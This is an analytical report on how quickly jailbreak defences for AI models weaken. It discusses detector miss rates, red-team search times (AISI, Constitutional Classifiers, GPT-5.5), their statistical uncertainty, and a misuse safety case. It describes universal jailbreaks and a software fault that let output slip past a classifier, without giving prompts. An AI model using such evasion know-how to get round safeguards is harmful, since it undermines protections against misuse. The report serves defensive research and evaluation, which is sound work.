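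Over the whole period, weekly self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, with the false-positive rate held at 0.1%. Retraining on correct labels did no better. In the last month, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% and the fixed one 5.5%, and monthly retraining worked as well as weekly.

Self-training works if each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the old detector to catch most of them. Suppose a new prompt appears ten times in a week with ten different harmful requests, and the detector catches nine. The new detector is then trained on nine correctly labelled examples containing the full prompt, and will probably catch it the next week. The simulated stream suits this method well because it draws thousands of attacks from fewer than 80 prompts. Real attackers also copy one another, but probably not as much.

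Self-training did much worse when the detector started with only one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% without any retraining. When it was retrained every two months, it missed 3.7%. A detector that starts with too many mistakes adds them to its own training data. Using only the half of the data the detector was least certain about also cancelled the benefit, even after a full month of human labels.

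Self-training can't help much with attacks that look nothing like the old ones. Two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak were absent from the dataset. Among those that produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A different system, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. If such attacks became common, the self-trained detector's miss rate would jump, and no one could have predicted the jump from its smooth record up to then.

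### Two million conversations and a single drop

A much larger study seems to describe a calmer situation. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. It reports that users' attacks did not become more complex or more toxic over time, while the answers became less toxic, and it questions the common view of an escalating arms race.

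The trend over time comes from WildChat alone, which supplied about 990,000 of the conversations. The other datasets either have no dates or cover only short periods. To save computing time, Creo and colleagues also analysed a sample of about 104,000 conversations, with at most 30,000 from each dataset.

The finding about complexity is compatible with the decline of the fixed detector. The complexity measures included length, variety of vocabulary and how far software can compress the text. A new jailbreak can match an old one on all of these and still use wording that was not in the detector's training data.

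Creo and colleagues also use an unusual definition of a jailbreak. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic classifier, Detoxify, gives both the user's text and the reply a toxicity score of at least 0.5, whatever the user intended. This definition would include an explicit story written at the user's request but exclude help with fraud if both the request and the reply were polite. Zhao and colleagues found that 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat were sexual, according to OpenAI's moderation tool. Detoxify flagged only 62% of the messages that this tool flagged, even at a threshold much lower than 0.5.

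The toxicity of answers fell once, in June 2023, and then stayed roughly level apart from a slight rise in the last month, so "decreasing over time" is misleading here too. Creo and colleagues measured the drop with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random later reply scores higher for toxicity than a random earlier one, minus the chance that it scores lower. The value was −0.217. Ignoring ties, a later reply was less toxic than an earlier one in about 61% of pairs.

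### Updated models, different users or different websites

Both research teams credit OpenAI for the drop, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to a model update on 27 June 2023. The timing fits, but tests with fixed prompts do not show a large improvement in GPT-3.5, the model behind 76% of WildChat conversations. Shen and colleagues tested three date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5 with the same forbidden questions inside the same widely shared jailbreaks.

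| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions answered without a jailbreak | Questions answered with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% |

The large improvement came with the November version of GPT-3.5, but it seems to have been a block on known jailbreaks, because the new version refused harmless sums inside the same prompts and answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak as often as before. WildChat's list of models does not include this version, which may be why the answers in WildChat show no second drop.

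The smaller test by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, also found little change in GPT-3.5 between March and June but a large gain for GPT-4. That gain can't explain why WildChat's answers stayed less toxic over the summer, because WildChat had no GPT-4 traffic from July to October, when the organisers had suspended that service to save money.

The June update could still be responsible if it made GPT-3.5 less sexually explicit without making it harder to jailbreak. Toxicity in WildChat is mostly sexual, whereas Shen and colleagues tested 13 kinds of forbidden question, including fraud and legal advice.

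The suspension of GPT-4 could also explain the drop in toxicity, since it changed the mix of models within days of the update. The spring versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 account for 7.1% and 25.0% of all WildChat conversations. If people used these versions mainly before July, GPT-4 had about 22% of the spring traffic. For its removal alone to halve the average toxicity of answers, GPT-4's answers would have had to be toxic about 5.5 times as often as GPT-3.5's. That is possible if people who wanted explicit content preferred GPT-4, but it is a strong assumption. The suspension more likely contributed to the drop than caused all of it.

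A change in users is harder to assess. The toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, which is evidence against a large shift in what people asked for. But a few heavy users can have a large effect in this dataset. The 211 people who used its most frequent jailbreak sent it about 18 times each, and a jailbreak can produce a toxic answer without sounding toxic. If some of these people left in June, answers could have become less toxic while the average toxicity of requests stayed the same. Ai2, the institute that runs WildChat, also cautions that the service mainly attracts developers and that its anonymity may encourage toxic use, so the trend in WildChat may not apply to ChatGPT's ordinary users.

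People who shared jailbreaks changed platforms, but too late to explain what happened in June. According to Shen and colleagues, Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62% of newly shared jailbreaks each month until August 2023. From September, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than 75%. This move could have helped keep WildChat's toxicity low in the autumn, if people who might have tried jailbreaks there went elsewhere.

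The same move affects the detector study. Piet and colleagues excluded 1,036 single-purpose role-play prompts, all from one of these websites, because they couldn't be combined with an arbitrary harmful request. The exclusion makes sense for a study of general-purpose jailbreaks, but it leaves out part of how attacks on models were changing at the time.

A better test of the June drop would use only WildChat's GPT-3.5 conversations from the weeks on either side of 27 June, and only from users who appear in both periods. An analyst could match users, though imperfectly, by the dataset's hashed IP addresses. The likely cause would be the update if the drop remained at full size, or the mix of models or users if it mostly disappeared.

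### Attack data from 2025 and 2026

All these attacks date from 2023 or early 2024, and the chat models of 2026 are very different. No public dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine dated jailbreaks, reliable labels and ordinary requests from the same period. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still cites the 2025 study by Piet and colleagues as its evidence that detectors degrade as attacks change.

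Large collections of jailbreak prompts exist, but each lacks something needed to estimate the speed of degradation. *SoK* (2025) presents JailbreakDB, which records the source and tactic of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, but not their dates. The largest public release of WildChat covers April 2023 to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait* (2026) notes that it contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. A detector test on that release would lack most of the successful attacks. *WildChat 4.8M Full* (2025) includes the toxic conversations, but access is restricted, and someone would still have to identify the ones that contain jailbreaks.

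The most recent collection, *sharetrawl*, contains 85,604 conversations from 2025 and 104,778 from 2026, and is available on request. People chose to share these conversations through public links. Someone who had just obtained instructions for a crime might well not share the conversation, so the collection could lack the attacks that matter most.

A provider has dated traffic but rarely has labels for it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a way to notice change without labels. The method compares a detector's latest 100 scores with 100 from the start and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ by more than a set amount. It caught 87% of the artificial shifts in the experiment, after about 40 requests on average.

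Either a rise in harmful requests or a loss of sensitivity can set off this kind of alarm, so an alarm alone does not show that the detector has become less accurate. A weekly count of flags has the same limitation. In Leong's tests, the starting requests were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful, so the scores would have changed even if the detector had classified every request correctly. False alarms were also 5.4 times as common on varied traffic, like that of a real product, unless Leong recalibrated the method. To estimate the miss rate after an alarm, the provider would still need people to label a sample of requests, including some that the detector had passed as harmless.

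## Red-team hours as a measure of how long safeguards hold

Unlike the attackers in Piet and colleagues' data, a red team sets out to beat the particular system being measured. It usually works with the developer's permission and reports what it finds. The hours it needs to beat the system are another measure of how well safeguards hold.

Red-teamers usually look for a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. The measure is the time an expert takes to find one that gets the system to comply with most of the requests on a list. That time reflects the whole product, including the model's own refusals and any classifiers that monitor the conversation.

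### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Red-teamers took 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known vulnerability. The second system took them more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

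The 40-fold figure is a comparison between two releases and does not track changes in either system over time. AISI ran the tests six months apart, so the two systems were about the same age when the red team attacked them. The second system's safeguards could have become much weaker a month after its test without affecting the figure.

The UK government announced the result as an improvement "between model generations", which suggests successive models from one developer. AISI does not name the systems or say whether the same company made both, and safeguards differ greatly between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, so the cost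 of jailbreaking them is known only to exceed about $14,000. The costs differed more than a hundredfold even though the models were tested at the same date.

The type of request matters almost as much. In the 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that jailbreaking a single model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful categories, a 30-fold difference.

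Newer models don't necessarily take longer to break. AISI found almost no correlation between general ability and resistance to attack among the models in a public attack competition (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them, and that effort could rise or fall with the next release.

AISI has published one comparable time since then. In spring 2026 its red team found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that, according to The Decoder, took six hours to develop. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what appears to be the same test. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, so the figure doesn't belong in the series for biological misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models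 in UK cyber evaluation* mentions "expert red-teamers" in the plural, and none of the three accounts makes clear whether six hours is elapsed time or the total hours worked by everyone involved.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A second timed search would have measured the same model before and after a change, which is rare. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no second Trends Report or new series of red-team times.

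### How little one search tells

Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of searching. The time to success, T, then follows an exponential distribution with some mean m:

P(T > t) = e^(−t/m)

If the expert succeeds after 7 hours, the 95% interval for the mean, m, runs from 1.9 to 276 hours. It excludes values of m that would make a 7-hour search surprisingly long or short. If m were 1.9 hours, only 2.5% of searches would last 7 hours or more. If m were 276 hours, only 2.5% would succeed within 7 hours.

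The same calculation for the 10-minute search gives a mean between about 3 minutes and 6.6 hours. The two intervals overlap.

Dividing each system's search time by its own true mean gives two values with the same distribution. The chance that either one is more than x times the other is 1/(1 + x), so their ratio lies between 1/39 and 39 in 95% of cases. An observed ratio of 40 between the systems' search times is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a true ratio of mean search times anywhere from about 1 (40/39) to 1,560 (40 × 39).

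More searches would narrow the range quickly.

| Searches on each system | 95% interval for the true ratio, if the averages differ 40-fold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 to 1,560 |
| 3 | 7 to 233 |
| 5 | 11 to 149 |
| 10 | 16 to 99 |

The published figure appears to rest on one search per system. AISI describes a "first test" and a "second test" and gives no uncertainty interval. The report's general rule is that each task was repeated ten times unless a caption states otherwise, but this fits automated tests better than a search by a person, who can't forget a jailbreak and look for it again. The caption in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* refers to the time taken by "an expert red-teamer".

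AISI also presents the pair as an example of progress, and it has tested more than 30 systems. If a red team made one search on each of five equally strong systems, the longest search would be more than 40 times the shortest about 23% of the time. For two systems chosen in advance, the chance is 5%.

The exponential assumption may be too pessimistic. If an expert had to complete five stages of similar length in order, search times would vary less, and one search per system would be as informative as five are in the table. The assumption may also be too optimistic, because experts probably try known weaknesses first and slow down once those fail. One search isn't enough to tell which is right. The kind of attack each system required is better evidence than the ratio. A public vulnerability was enough for the first system, while the second required something new.

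### Thousands of hours without a success

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report a much larger dataset in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one checking what users wrote and the other checking the model's replies. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for each report. To earn the full amount, a participant needed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part and submitted 113 reports, none of which met this standard.

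The researchers estimate from usage logs and participants' own accounts that the search took 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

If the hazard per hour is constant and the same for every red-teamer, their hours can be added together, and the rule of three applies to hours instead of trials. With no successes in 4,720 hours, the 95% upper limit on the hazard is 3/4,720 per hour, so the mean time to success is at least about 1,600 hours. The low estimate of 3,242 hours gives a minimum of about 1,100 hours.

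These limits are far above AISI's 7 hours, but a motivated newcomer achieves less in an hour than an AISI expert does. If people as skilled as AISI's experts supplied 5% of the hours, they spent 236 hours without success, and the lower limit on their mean time to success is 79 hours. That is within the interval of 1.9 to 276 hours from AISI's single search, so the two results are consistent.

Adding up the hours also treats 183 people who worked about 26 hours each as equivalent to one person who worked 4,720. If one person needs to spend 100 hours learning about a system to find a universal jailbreak, few participants would have come close to that, however many took part.

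The result depends heavily on what counts as a success. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. If all nine counted as successes and were independent, the mean would be about 520 hours per success, with a 95% interval from 280 to 1,150. But many of the high scores came from weaknesses in the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or collected points with very long answers.

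One report did appear to succeed, because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues exclude it because the classifier had worked, but a user who exploited the same fault in a public product would still have the answers. Counting it gives one success in 4,720 hours and reduces the lower limit on the mean from 1,600 hours to about 1,000.

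The tested system was also impractical, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons information, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts. Participants in the bounty programme never attacked that version, so their 4,720 hours do not directly measure how long it would withstand attacks.

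### Why age, date and release can't be separated

Suppose a red team has enough searches to know the mean times exactly. It tests one model at release and finds a mean of 8 hours, then 4 hours six months later. A second model, released when the first is six months old, takes 16 hours at release and 8 hours six months after that. Three things could affect these times:

- the model's age, A, because people discover and share its particular weaknesses, or the provider patches them
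- the calendar date, C, because attackers' general tools and skills change
- the release date, R, because developers build newer models with different safeguards

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the mean time, so that adding 1 to y doubles the time, and count A, C and R in half-years. If each has a steady effect,

y = c + αA + δC + ρR

But a model's age is the time since its release, so C = R + A. Substituting this gives

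y = c + (α + δ)A + (ρ + δ)R

The data determine only the two sums, α + δ and ρ + δ. Adding any number k to α and ρ and subtracting it from δ leaves every prediction unchanged. In the example, α + δ is −1 and ρ + δ is +1, and each row of the table fits all four measurements exactly.

| Effect of a later date on search time | Effect of the model's age | Effect of a later release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Halves it every six months | Doubles it every six months |
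| Halves it every six months | None | Quadruples it every six months |
| Doubles it every six months | Quarters it every six months | None |

In the first row, attackers' tools do not improve, but each model's secrets leak out. In the second, the tools improve quickly and developers improve even faster. In the third, developers have made no progress and the testers have become slower, perhaps because their best people left. Demographers have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, year and generation.

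Testing more models on more dates doesn't help, because C = R + A holds for every test. Testing both models on the same day doesn't help either, because the newer model is also the younger one. But it is only the steady parts of the three effects that can't be separated. If the times for every model dropped sharply in the same month, a change in attackers' tools would be the natural explanation.

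A provider may not need to separate them. To forecast how well its current model will resist attackers as they change over time, it needs only α + δ, which it can measure by testing that model repeatedly. Because the two systems in AISI's comparison were about the same age, the comparison gives an estimate of ρ + δ, mixed with any difference between companies. Even an exact value of ρ + δ would not narrow down the rate of decline for a single model.

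To learn why the times change, the red team has to hold one of the three effects at a known value. It could attack a frozen copy of the old model with current tools, ignoring everything published about that model in particular. The copy has not changed and the testers don't use its known weaknesses, so α is zero by design, and a fall from 8 to 4 hours would measure the improvement in attackers' tools. Alternatively, the red team could attack the live product with a fixed set of tools and testers of the same skill. This sets δ to zero, so any change in the search time comes from patches or from what people have learned about the product.

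Either design needs many people. A tester who has broken a model once already knows how, so the second round requires new testers of similar ability. If search times are exponentially distributed, a red team would need about 33 searches on each date for an 80% chance of detecting that the mean time had halved. If the mean fell from 8 hours to 4, a single comparison would take nearly 400 hours of expert work.

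Assumptions about direction are easier to justify. If attackers' tools never get worse and ageing never makes a model harder to break, neither α nor δ can be above zero. This rules out the third row of the table, and newer releases must have become two to four times as hard to break every six months. But patching can make a live product harder to break as it ages, as OpenAI intended with its updates to GPT-5.5, so the second assumption is safe only for a frozen model.

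### From red-team time to an estimate of risk

A provider that knows how long its safeguards hold must still decide whether that is long enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold.

The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that a malicious user would need answered. Each red-teamer tries to get as many answers as possible, and the developer plots the number of answers against the time spent. This curve contains more information than the time to a single universal jailbreak because it also records partial success. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the developer lets red-teamers continue after a bannable offence and adds the time a real user would need to get a new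 account. A separate team measures that time.

The next step converts time into risk. Clymer and colleagues consider novices who attempt some large-scale harm and who give up after varying amounts of time. The annual risk is

R = a × D × the average of p(t) over all novices

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests a time t. Safeguards do not change how useful each answer is. They delay it. If a novice could get r answers from an unprotected assistant in a time r/Q, and evading the safeguards for those answers takes a further time E(r), then

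p(r/Q + E(r)), with safeguards = p(r/Q), without safeguards

Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt. Each needs 100 answers, can use two a day, and has a 10% chance of success after obtaining them all. With an unprotected assistant, a novice would need 50 days to get the answers. If evading the safeguards adds a total of 70 days, the novice needs 120 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
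|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 200 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 50 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Safeguards that take 70 days to evade | 120 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Safeguards that take 35 days to evade | 85 | 20% | 0.20 |

The assistant's contribution, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the difference from the first row. It is 0.07 successes a year with the 70-day safeguards and rises to 0.17, or 2.4 times as much, if the evasion time halves. Halving the red-team time can therefore more than double the risk or barely change it, depending on how many people would give up between the shorter time and the longer one.

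Those persistence figures come from experts' judgement. If 20% of novices, rather than 10%, would persist for 120 days, the uplift would be 0.17 even with the original safeguards. An error of that size is plausible, and it would have as large an effect here as halving the evasion time. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that it is generally more helpful than no model, and that developers can choose cautious values, although too much caution would produce constant false alarms.

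Some of the caution is by design, since the red team is more skilled than the novices, may attempt the requests in any order, and gets feedback on its answers. AISI likewise expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. The assumption that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as an unprotected one may be close to the truth, though it also sounds cautious. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost about a third of its performance on average, while the most capable models lost almost none under the most advanced jailbreaks.

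### Continued testing and the one-month response

A test before release can't establish how long safeguards will hold, because many more people start looking for jailbreaks afterwards. In the safety case, the red team therefore keeps working for as long as the product is available. It can spend months on one idea, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Each new result changes the evasion curve and so the estimated risk. If a forecast puts the risk above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

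The one-month period gives the developer enough time to act only if risk stays below the threshold until the month ends. The developer can wait until risk reaches 91% of the threshold if it rises by 10% a month, but has to act at 25% if it quadruples each month. Choosing the trigger therefore requires an estimate of how fast risk is rising, and two searches, one before release and one a few months later, would give a very poor estimate.

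Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless overnight, rather than a gradual weakening. Novices who are partway through an attempt then progress as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant. With the example settings, the annualised risk still takes three months to cross the threshold, because an attempt takes a long time even with full assistance. A one-month response is therefore fast enough in this simulation if the jailbreak is discovered within two months.

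The three-month figure assumes, among other things, that the jailbreak does not attract more attempts, which is doubtful if it becomes famous, and that the harm takes weeks or months to carry out. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in days, and leave such cases as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may be such cases, and the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 concerned cyber requests. Clymer and colleagues also call the one-month figure arbitrary, a placeholder for however long a real developer would need.

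The developer also has to learn about the jailbreak, because one that took an expert 7 hours to develop may take the next person minutes to paste. Once the jailbreak is public, the safety case can account for this, because the red team may use it too and the evasion time in the next test will drop sharply. If the jailbreak circulates privately, the measured time could stay the same while the real time is close to zero.

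How soon somebody finds a jailbreak depends on the hazard per hour and on how many hours people spend searching. If finding one takes a mean of 1,600 hours, attackers who together spend 200 hours a day would need 8 days on average, and those who spend 2,000 hours a day would need less than one. Outsiders don't know how many hours the public spends attacking a product, so they can't predict when a jailbreak will be found from red-team hours alone.

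Reporting may also be slow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Any delay in reporting uses up part of the two months. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays for reported jailbreaks and updates its safeguards every 24 hours, which would help if people reported the jailbreaks they found.

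Some of this already happens. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, fixes them and tests again, and that it will run automated attacks continuously while the model is in use. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced its own automated technique, which it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

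Automation makes repeated measurement easier, since software can search the same model many times without carrying anything over from earlier attempts, and can stay the same from year to year. It also makes human hours harder to interpret. If an expert spends one hour setting up a program that then searches for a week, the search counts as one hour of expert time, and an hour of setup next year may produce a far more powerful search. Evaluators who track red-team times need to record the computing power and software used with each hour, or better tools for attackers will look like weaker safeguards.
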